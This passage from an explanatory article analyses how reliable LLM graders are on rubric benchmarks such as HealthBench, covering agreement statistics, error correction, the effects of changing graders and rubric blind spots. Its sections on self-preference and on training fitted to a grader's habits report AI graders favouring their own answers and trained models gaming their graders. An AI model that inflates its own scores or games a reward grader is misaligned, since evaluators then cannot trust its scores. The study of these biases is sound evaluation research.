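| Grok3 DeepSearch (lowest score) | 82.9% | 0.65 |

This is probably because weak reports leave many things out entirely, and graders can easily agree that something is missing. Stronger reports cover more of the criteria in some form, so graders have to decide whether the coverage is good enough. On the most important criteria, kappa for the strongest system fell to 0.31.

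Gemini and Claude disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 verdicts. In 452 of these (75 percent), Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. Random mistakes by two equally strict graders would split about evenly, so Gemini is clearly more lenient. The test can't show which grader is more accurate, because no experts graded the same reports.

If this pattern is general, a grader validated on last year's models may be less reliable on this year's better ones. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began checking for this early on. When a new model was much more capable or came from an unfamiliar family, experts generally graded 50 of its answers for each set of questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that the institute's graders typically reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.90 with experts, depending on whose answers they graded. The institute checked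 for bias separately, by comparing how often experts and the grader marked answers as correct.

Fifty answers are enough to catch a grader that fails badly on a new model, but too few to detect a small bias, because at 80 percent agreement the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

Average agreement can also hide a criterion that the grader usually gets wrong. *Autorubric* reports a run on RiceChem's chemistry answers in which Gemini 3 Flash had an overall kappa of 0.59 with the teaching assistants. On one criterion, for a *partial* explanation of how potential energy relates to ionization energy, it disagreed with them 27 times out of 32, tending to give credit where they hadn't. The rubric has a separate criterion for a full explanation, so Gemini may have counted full explanations as partial ones. An expert could fix this by adding a few words to the criterion, but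 only after looking at the results for each criterion.

### Benchmarks for graders

Some researchers now build benchmarks that test the graders themselves. They usually report *balanced accuracy*, which is 100 percent minus the average of the false credit rate and the missed credit rate. A grader that guesses at random gets 50 percent on average.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 verdicts on research reports and on records of AI agents writing code. Two groups of people independently marked every criterion, and the researchers settled the disagreements. On research reports, the best of 18 automated graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7 percent, and the people scored 94.5 percent. On coding records, the best grader, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4 percent, and the people scored 90.5 percent.

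The best graders are about as accurate as trained annotators on clear criteria. Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6 percent of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so graders would probably do worse on the rubrics as first written. The coding records are harder to grade than the research reports, partly because they are about seven times as long, averaging 49,400 tokens. Graders erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as enough or by demanding things the criterion didn't ask for. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding records and too lenient on research reports, so a grader's bias on one kind of answer doesn't predict its bias on another.

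Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed *RubricEval* as a difficult test of whether graders can tell if an answer follows instructions. It contains only criteria on which four graders disagreed when they were given the whole checklist. If the four agreed when they judged a criterion on its own, it went into the easy set. Otherwise two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, judged it, and the verdicts on which they agreed became the hard set.

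| Grader | Easy set (2,034 verdicts) | Hard set (1,452 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were barely better than guessing. This suggests that they are unreliable on borderline criteria, but they would be right far more often on a typical rubric, where most verdicts aren't disputed. The o3 model's lead is suspect because o3 helped produce the reference labels. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85 percent of them, so differences of a few points between the top graders mean little.

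Both benchmarks also compare judging criteria separately with judging several at once. Every grader that Peng and colleagues tried did worse on coding records when given four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten percentage points. On research reports, the effects were small and mixed. Separate calls are therefore worthwhile mainly for very long records. In *RubricEval*, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2 percent with separate calls and 70.4 percent with the whole checklist. This comparison is biased towards separate calls, because the benchmark consists of criteria that caused trouble in checklists and takes its easy labels from separate calls.

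### Random error and shared bias

Averaging over many answers reduces random error but not bias, as does adding more criteria. If the random error in each answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.12, the error in the average over HealthBench's 5,000 conversations has a standard deviation of 0.12 ÷ √5,000, or about 0.002. If the grader also scores every answer 0.05 too high, the average will be 0.05 too high as well.

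Researchers can measure random error by repeating the grading, and for many graders it is fairly small. In *Rubricon* (2026), which tests methods for writing rubrics automatically, eight runs of GPT-5 mini agreed on 97.2 percent of criteria. When Peng and colleagues took a majority vote across several runs, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

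Different graders often make different mistakes. Three of the best graders that Peng and colleagues tested shared only 16 percent of their errors on research reports and 21 percent on coding records. This is encouraging for panels of graders, although the overlap is still roughly three to four times what independent mistakes would produce.

In the military benchmark, the three graders agreed with each other at kappas of 0.61 to 0.70, but with the planners' majority at only 0.34 to 0.54. The two ranges come from different sets of briefs, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that language models interpret some criteria differently from planners. Close agreement within a panel makes such a shared bias harder to notice.

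*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) found that rewriting rubrics made automated graders agree more with each other but not with people. The study used five graders from three companies. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the graders disagreed most and, for comparison, the same number of other parts.

On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised the graders' agreement with each other, measured by alpha, from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting other parts left it at 0.572. Their agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within the margin of error. On HealthBench and a set of casual conversations, neither kind of agreement changed clearly. The HealthBench test was weak because the rewriting affected only 15 percent of the verdicts.

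In the baker's rubric, for example, graders might disagree about whether an answer that says "the stretchy dough holds the gas in" meets the criterion on gluten. If a model changes the criterion to "Uses the word gluten", they will all mark the answer as not meeting it. But if the baker would have accepted "stretchy dough", the graders now agree on the wrong verdict.

Disagreement among graders still helps decide what experts should check. *RubricEval* compared four graders with people on 506 verdicts. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6 percent of the time, but when they split, the majority was right only 69.5 percent of the time. In *FinResearchBench II*, human analysts also disagreed on 60 percent of the criteria that split the graders, which suggests that the wording was often at fault. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human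 verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

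## What happens to the score when the grader is changed?

OpenAI graded HealthBench with GPT-4.1, one of its own models. Researchers who rerun the benchmark often use a cheaper or newer grader, which can raise the score of the same tested model by more than ten points. Much of this difference comes from the grader's false credit rate F and missed credit rate M.

### How errors shift and compress scores

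The previous section's formula for the score, m(1 − M) + (1 − m)F, applies when all criteria are positive and carry equal points. Here m is the share of criteria that an answer truly meets. Rearranged, the formula is

score = F + (1 − F − M) × m.

This is a straight line in m, with a slope below 1 whenever the grader makes mistakes. For a grader with F = 0.20 and M = 0.05, the line is 0.20 + 0.75m.

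| True score | Expected score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | +0.14 |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | +0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.04 |

Weak answers gain most because they fail more criteria, so the grader has more chances to award false credit. The gap between the first two answers shrinks by a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.225, but their order stays the same.

The formula also works for unequal points if m is the share of points and the grader is equally accurate on large and small criteria. Penalties have the opposite effect, because marking one as "met" subtracts points. The insulin rubric has 22 positive points and 10 penalty points. A grader that wrongly marks 20 percent of absent faults as present would deduct 2 points on average from a faultless answer, lowering its score by 0.09.

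Replacing the grader changes the score by (1 − m) times the difference in false credit (F), minus m times the difference in missed credit (M). Two graders' scores will therefore differ most on hard questions, where answers fail many criteria, if the graders differ mainly in false credit, and on easy questions if they differ mainly in missed credit.

### Correcting for the errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to reverse such errors in 1978, for medical screening tests that miss some patients and wrongly flag others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders. Solving the formula above for m gives

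m = (score − F) ÷ (1 − F − M).

With the error rates from the example, a score of 0.6125 becomes (0.6125 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 0.55, which is the true value.

The grader's false positive rate (F) and miss rate (M) have to be estimated from a sample that experts have also marked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, had GPT-5.4 decide whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, F was 0.032 and M was 0.129, and the study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. If GPT-5.4 called 10 percent of the pairs in a group similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1 percent.

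Small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI systems recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue it had only three labelled examples of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. To estimate an F of about 0.20 to within 0.05, experts would have to identify roughly 250 criteria that answers truly fail.

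The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in the answers being corrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how large the error can be when this assumption fails. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 0.127 lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 0.330.

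The correction failed because Mistral Large was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The slope 1 − F − M was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias. However, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.635 to +0.528, because dividing by a slope near zero magnifies sampling error.

Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from the experts' average on a sample of each model's own answers and uses the grader's verdicts on other answers only to refine that average. With PPI++, Gemma came out ahead, but by 0.149, about three times the true difference. The method also requires new expert labels for every model, which reduces the saving from automated grading.

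### The same benchmark with different graders

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared OpenAI's scores with those from their Gemma-4-31B grader, which had matched physicians well on HealthBench's consensus criteria. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at its low reasoning setting, then had Qwen3-30B-A3B regrade the same answers. Scores are percentages.

| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
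|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as published by OpenAI | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The Gemma and Qwen scores differ by 9.4 points on the full benchmark and 15.8 on Hard, although both graders scored the same answers. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less direct because OpenAI collected its own answers from the model, but the different answers are unlikely to explain the gap. Even at the high reasoning setting, OpenAI reported only 57.6 on the full benchmark and 30.0 on Hard, lower than Gemma's scores for the low-setting answers.

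Gemma's extra credit is larger on Hard (11.6 points) than on the full benchmark (6.9), as the formula predicts for a grader with more false credit. But a line through those two results would give 91.7 on Consensus, and Gemma gave 84.2. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the broad consensus criteria, so no single constant can convert the scores. The physicians' verdicts cover only the consensus criteria, so using them to correct a full HealthBench score could move it in the wrong direction.

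Inspect Evals reran parts of HealthBench with GPT-4o mini as the grader. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o answered all 5,000 questions, while the other results come from 250 questions each.

| Model and question set | Published score | Score with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, full | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, full | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full | 0.35 | 0.387 |
| o1, full | 0.42 | 0.398 |
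| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full | 0.52 | 0.466 |
| o3, full | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hard | 0.02 | 0.205 |
| o1, Hard | 0.08 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hard | 0.19 | 0.243 |

Low scores rose and high scores fell, which is consistent with compression. A line fitted to the six full-benchmark results has a slope of about 0.65. On Hard, the line predicts 0.18 for o1 and 0.25 for Gemini, close to their actual scores. For Claude, it predicts only 0.14, compared with an actual score of 0.205, so the grader probably explains much of the rise from 0.02, but not all. The small sample and differences in settings may account for the rest.

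Rerunning an evaluation with the original grader can reproduce the published score almost exactly. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 Hard conversations, also using GPT-4.1 as the grader, with OpenAI's grading settings. They got 0.157, compared with OpenAI's published score of 0.16.

### When the ranking survives

Flathers and colleagues then took the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health and collected answers from 20 models. Three graders marked the same stored answers. Five of the 20 models show the pattern:

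| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader | GPT-4.1 as grader | Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.586 | 0.600 | 0.695 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.569 | 0.588 | 0.672 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.490 | 0.497 | 0.613 |
| Mistral Small | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.453 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.273 |

The scores Gemini gave as a grader averaged 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku's, yet all three graders ranked the models almost identically. Kendall's tau was between 0.926 and 0.947, so any two graders ordered only about five to seven of the 190 pairs of models differently. Most of these models have scores that are far apart, which makes the ranking easy to preserve.

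Rankings are less stable when scores are close. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model with different graders supplying the reward. GPT-4o mini scored the copies' answers on the English part of HealthBench, and GLM-5.3 Flash, from another developer, then regraded the same answers.

| Grader used in training | GPT-4o mini's score | GLM-5.3 Flash's score | Change |
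|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

The best model stayed first, but three of the 21 pairs of models changed order. The copy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as its only grader rose from fourth to second. The two copies trained with only a GPT model as grader lost the most points, perhaps because training had fitted their answers to the way GPT models grade. The models' score changes differed by up to 4.4 points, so a lead of two or three points under one grader is weak evidence that a model is better.

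Graders can differ in strictness even when a criterion is explicit. In a related training run, one rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued the opposite, yet GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash rated it 1.96. Across four such runs, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.61 percent of the cases that Liu and colleagues excluded for strong disagreement.

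### A study in which the grader hardly mattered

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found almost no difference between graders. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded every answer three times. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, overall differences between graders for 0.2 percent, and disagreements between graders about particular answers for 4.3 percent.

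The choice of grader can explain little of the variance in answers' scores and still shift a benchmark score noticeably. If answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and one grader gives every answer 0.05 more than another, the choice of grader accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance but moves the benchmark score by five points. In Lin's study, the shifts were small. The six graders' average marks ranged from 0.862 to 0.889, and adding six set-ups of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 widened the range to 0.845 to 0.889.

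Lin attributes this stability to the official answers that came with most questions. To test this, the six graders marked twelve of the questions again with less guidance. Reliability here means the share of score variance that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders.

| What the grader received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
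| Neither | 0.628 |

When graders had no guidance, scores also rose by 0.074 on average. The effect depended on whether a grader could work out the answer itself. Scores on a mathematics question still separated the models' answers as well as before, but scores on questions that need the official answer kept only 30 to 36 percent of their original spread.

This is good evidence that an official answer makes graders more consistent, but it doesn't show that criteria contribute little. Lin never tested the setup HealthBench uses, in which graders get criteria but no official answer. A self-contained criterion, such as "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", includes the part of the answer that the grader needs.

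Graders can disagree even when they have a reference to compare against. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes coding benchmarks at Meta in which graders compare an AI agent's code with the change the company adopted. On two of these benchmarks, the choice of grader accounted for 11 to 24 percent of the variation in scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, though both ranked them in the same order. Good code can differ from the reference in many ways, so a grader still has to decide which differences matter.

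Official answers therefore probably explain much of the difference between Lin's result and HealthBench's, but mainly for questions where the official answer determines the verdict. Lin's graders were also all recent and capable, whereas GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B are older and smaller. Because no human marked the exam answers, the study shows that the graders agreed with each other but not whether their marks were right.

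### Self-preference

A grader may also give more false credit to its own answers than to other models' answers. Suppose F, the share of unmet criteria that the grader wrongly marks as met, is 0.20 for other models' answers and 0.30 for its own. If one of its own answers meets 55 percent of the criteria, that answer gains an extra 0.45 × 0.10, or 4.5 points. Correcting every model's score with the same F would not remove this advantage.

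Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as both writers and graders. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a test that a program could run, so the correct verdict was known. GPT-5's false credit rate was 20 times as high on its own code as on code from unrelated models.

That ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 got 97 percent of all verdicts right and rarely gave other models false credit. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard to grade. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups but fell to zero in the easiest. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve graders clearly favoured their own answers.

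HealthBench has no such objective verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five graders as the reference and subtracted each grader's general leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points, and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. Some of Gemma's overrating is probably compression rather than favouritism, since four unrelated Llama and Qwen graders also overrated its answers, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. Compression can't explain GPT-5's overrating, because most of the other graders underrated GPT-5's answers.

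Flathers and colleagues found no clear self-preference after adjusting for strictness. Their graders favoured models from their own families by 0.4 to 0.9 points, within the margin of error. Lin found none either, though with only two model families. These results are compatible if self-preference varies between graders. Claude Haiku 4.5, which both HealthBench studies tested, favoured its own answers by 1.0 points in one and its own family by 0.9 in the other.

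A majority vote of graders from five families reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't remove it. On HealthBench, the bias was stronger for negative criteria and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. The simplest precaution is to choose a grader from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. Where that isn't possible, a second grader from another family should mark the same answers.

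### Replacing a retired grader

Companies withdraw and alter their models, so a benchmark may still be in use after its original grader is gone. Liu and colleagues had to switch from DeepSeek-V3.1 to a newer version for some runs because the service no longer returned the token probabilities their method needs. Inspect Evals still uses GPT-4o mini by default, although it calls the model outdated. Three candidate graders had shown no significant difference in agreement with physicians. Keeping the old grader, while it is available, lets new results be compared with earlier ones, but its errors remain in the scores.

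The best way to prepare for a change of grader is to save every answer and grade a common set with both graders before the old one becomes unavailable. Shahidi and colleagues hadn't saved their agents' code, so they had to run the models again to test other graders. Fiedler points out that testing a new grader on answers experts have already marked gives its error rates without new labels. Those rates apply only to answers similar to the marked ones.

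Scores from the common set can also be used to convert old results to the new grader's scale. In the mental-health data, a straight line through the best and worst models' scores converts GPT-4.1's scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash's with an error of at most 0.016 for the other 18 models. That is accurate enough to continue a chart of progress over several years, but not to rank the top five models, whose scores under GPT-4.1 lie within 0.012 of each other. For a current ranking, the new grader should mark every listed model's saved answers.

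If the old grader is no longer available and nobody saved the answers, the old and new scores belong in separate series. Any pass threshold also has to be reset, because more answers will pass a threshold chosen for a strict grader if the new grader is lenient.

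## What can a rubric score fail to notice?

A rubric score depends only on the grader's verdicts, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Two answers that meet the same criteria and contain the same listed faults get the same score, whatever else they contain.

### False statements that no criterion mentions

Suppose an answer to the baker's question explains that yeast makes carbon dioxide and gluten traps it, then adds that raw dough is safe to eat. That claim is false, since raw flour can carry harmful bacteria, but the answer still scores 10 out of 10 because the claim isn't about yeast.

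Language models that audit medical rubrics report missing criteria in most of them. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often such gaps let real errors go undetected. They added a single medical error to an answer and graded the original and altered versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

The researchers started from a list of 13 types of error and revised it with clinicians. OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from three medical benchmarks, including 500 from HealthBench. Two other models selected the types of error that could fit each answer, since a dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. When both selected the same type, a small Gemini model inserted an error of that type and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program limited the size of the edit, to at most six tokens for a dosage error. Another model checked that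 the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. The researchers allowed one more attempt at a failed edit before discarding it.

One edited answer, about a child's ear infection, recommended aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the edited HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3 percent of the reviews, the reviewer said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

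Most errors left the score unchanged:

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The rises are probably mostly grading noise, because an added error should rarely earn points. When the researchers regraded the HealthBench pairs on another day, 13 percent moved to a different column. If noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, the errors themselves lowered the score in only about 20 percent of HealthBench pairs, 9 percent of LiveMedBench pairs and 3 percent of HealthBench Professional pairs.

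The next table gives the HealthBench results for each type of error. For the last column, three models judged whether any of the question's criteria concerned the content that the error changed.

| Type of error | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (plays down an urgent problem) | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Treatment contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
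| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Over-triage (treats a minor problem as urgent) | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 80% |
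| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold or target number | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |
| Failure to ask for information (6 pairs) | 0% | 67.0% | 33.0% | 33% |

A doctor writing a rubric about chest pain can predict that a good answer will recommend urgent care, but can't list every number an answer might get wrong. Wrong doses and thresholds are among the errors that most often go undetected, yet every reviewer who saw one said it could change the patient's care. Invented evidence was the most common error in the experiment, but reviewers said it could affect care in only half of their reviews.

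Across all types, 66 percent of the errors had no relevant criterion, so even a perfect grader would miss them, apart from any that HealthBench's general criteria caught. It would probably miss some of the others too, because a criterion that merely mentioned a drug counted as relevant to an error in its dose.

Better graders help a little. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, scores fell in 30.8 percent of cases and rose in 9.3 percent with GPT-4.1 as the grader. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they fell in 39.8 percent and rose in 8.6 percent. The difference between falls and rises grew from about 21 to 31 percentage points, but even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores did not change in about half of the pairs.

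Having more criteria helps less. The share of scores that fell exceeded the share that rose by about 15 percentage points for HealthBench questions with 2 to 6 criteria, and by about 19 points for questions with 16 to 31, which is not a clear difference. The extra criteria changed more scores, but often in the wrong direction.

These figures don't show how often models make such errors on their own. Nobody checked the original answers for mistakes, so some of the "correct" versions may also have contained errors. The results also depend on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers used OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker medical model, scores fell in 46.7 percent of pairs, partly because its answers were shorter. This suggests that errors are harder to detect in the long, polished answers of stronger models.

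### Correct answers that the authors did not foresee

A rubric can also give a good answer too few points. Someone might answer the baker's question by explaining soda bread, in which baking soda reacts with buttermilk to release carbon dioxide. This correctly explains why one kind of bread dough rises, but it scores 0 because it mentions neither yeast nor gluten.

The evidence on how often this happens is mostly indirect. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. For each question, a language model turned the instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria. The researchers class 339 of the questions as subjective and tell the grader that these have no objectively correct answer. But the criteria still come from one instructor's solution,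 so a well-argued answer that takes a different approach can lose points.

If this happened often, subjective questions should have lower scores than objective ones. The averages differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which is somewhat reassuring, although the subjective questions may be easier in other ways.

The same study shows how much a rubric depends on its author. Three people with experience of grading business cases each wrote their own rubric for the same ten questions, using the same case and instructor's solution. Each then used it to grade a model's answer before seeing the automated rubric or score. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria.

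Differences between rubrics for the same question can change a score a lot. Suppose an answer analyses a market well but leaves out the financial calculation. One author writes eight criteria about the market and one about the calculation, so the answer scores 8/9, or 0.89. Another author writes the same eight but splits the calculation into four criteria, and the score drops to 8/12, or 0.67. In one real case, the human scores for a single answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The number of criteria may even understate how much authors disagree, because two rubrics of equal length can contain different criteria.

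Automated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, which is fairly loose, but people didn't agree closely with each other either. The automated score was within ten percentage points of the human score 40 percent of the time, while two human scores were that close 46.7 percent of the time. Automated scores were 6.4 points higher on average. Each person used a different rubric, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was about what to look for and how much was about whether the answer contained it.

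Ten questions is also a very small sample. Even if all 30 human scores were independent, the 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.75. The three graders rated all of the automated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable. This suggests that several quite different rubrics can seem reasonable for the same question, so a benchmark score partly depends on which one its authors happened to write.

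Rubrics can leave room for unforeseen approaches by specifying what an answer must achieve instead of how. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used such rubrics for 15 open research problems, which have no known solution to compare an answer with. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, each proposed one or more unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions. The AI agents that wrote papers on these problems received all the conditions in advance but could choose much of the method.

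To test the rubrics, the researchers asked scientists to judge papers written by three of the agents, without telling them which agent wrote which. They split the scientists' replies into separate criticisms and, for each one, checked whether any criterion covered it and whether the automated verdict agreed with the scientist.

| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Covered by a criterion | Verdict agreed, where covered |
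|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the stated direction | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75.3% | 63.6% |

The rubrics reproduced all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met the stated direction, although experts wrote them before seeing any of the papers. This shows that experts can specify in advance much of what they will look for, even when nobody knows the answer. But it is a weak test of whether the rubrics would identify a successful paper. The study records the 41 judgments as criticisms, and the grader found that none of the 135 papers in the benchmark met all of the scientists' success conditions. A grader that failed every paper would probably have agreed with most of the 41 judgments.

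The rubrics did much worse on scientific merit. Multiplying the two percentages shows that the automated grading reproduced about 78 percent of the reviewers' criticisms but only 48 percent of those about quality and impact.

### Answers that meet the criteria but do not hang together

Here is another answer to the baker's question: "Yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide. Flour contains gluten, which traps gas. Bread is a staple food in many countries." It earns all 10 points but omits that the trapped gas makes the dough rise. Each criterion tests for a single fact, and none tests whether the facts together form an explanation.

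One scientist who read a research paper for Lee and colleagues complained that it did "not tell a story" or guide the reader through its findings, but the rubric had no criterion for this.

Another case is more worrying because two criteria did address the problem. They covered whether a paper on modelling the forces between atoms based its method on published work and engaged seriously with that work. The grader marked both as met, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons but objected that they didn't explain why the new method took the form it did. A grader can easily check for comparisons but has to follow the whole paper to judge whether they support the argument.

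A rubric could include a criterion such as "The conclusion follows from the reasons given". Graders would probably apply it less consistently than a criterion about a single fact, and it would be only one of many criteria in the points total. Lee and colleagues leave such judgments to expert reviewers.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest way to catch errors a rubric doesn't list is to add general criteria, such as "Contains no false statements", but these rely on the grader's own knowledge. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 medical questions, each with one correct and one false answer. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so chance would be 0.5. With 12 general criteria, GPT-4.1 reached 0.794, but the much smaller Qwen3-14B reached only 0.583. With about 29 specific criteria per question, they reached 0.826 and 0.785.

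The specific criteria had an unfair advantage, because the model that wrote them could read the research summary behind each correct answer. Still, the comparison shows that specific criteria can make up for much of what a weak grader doesn't know. Graders also agree less on general criteria. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.31 on the criteria that HealthBench shares between questions, compared with 0.75 on criteria written for a single question.

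Farrow and colleagues also wrote a 7-point penalty for each of their 13 types of error. Using these penalties, GPT-4.1 detected 90.6 percent of the invented evidence and 61.8 percent of the treatment errors, but only 30.8 percent of the wrong doses and 16.7 percent of the wrong thresholds. The penalty for failing to ask for information applied to about 45 percent of the unedited answers, so it would have taken about 3 points off their average.

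Even GPT-4.1's success at detecting invented evidence is misleading. When the invented studies in 30 answers were replaced with real ones published after 2024, it still called 29 of them fabricated. It did the same for 8 of 10 real studies published before 2024. It seems to have reacted to unfamiliar citations instead of recognising false ones, so this penalty would lower the scores of answers that cite real research.

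General criteria work better when the grader can check an answer against a record. Lee and colleagues required every number in a paper to match the agent's stored results, and the grader found contradictions in 85 of 135 papers. No one had to specify in advance which numbers might be wrong. Grading this way takes much longer, though. The 135 papers took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each.

Medical answers have no such record, but a separate fact-checker can search for evidence. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split answers into claims, search the web for each claim and decide whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, excluding errors of omission, which leave no claim to check. The fact-checker picked out the false claim in 88.7 percent of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5 percent of those, so it detected about 78 percent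 of the errors.

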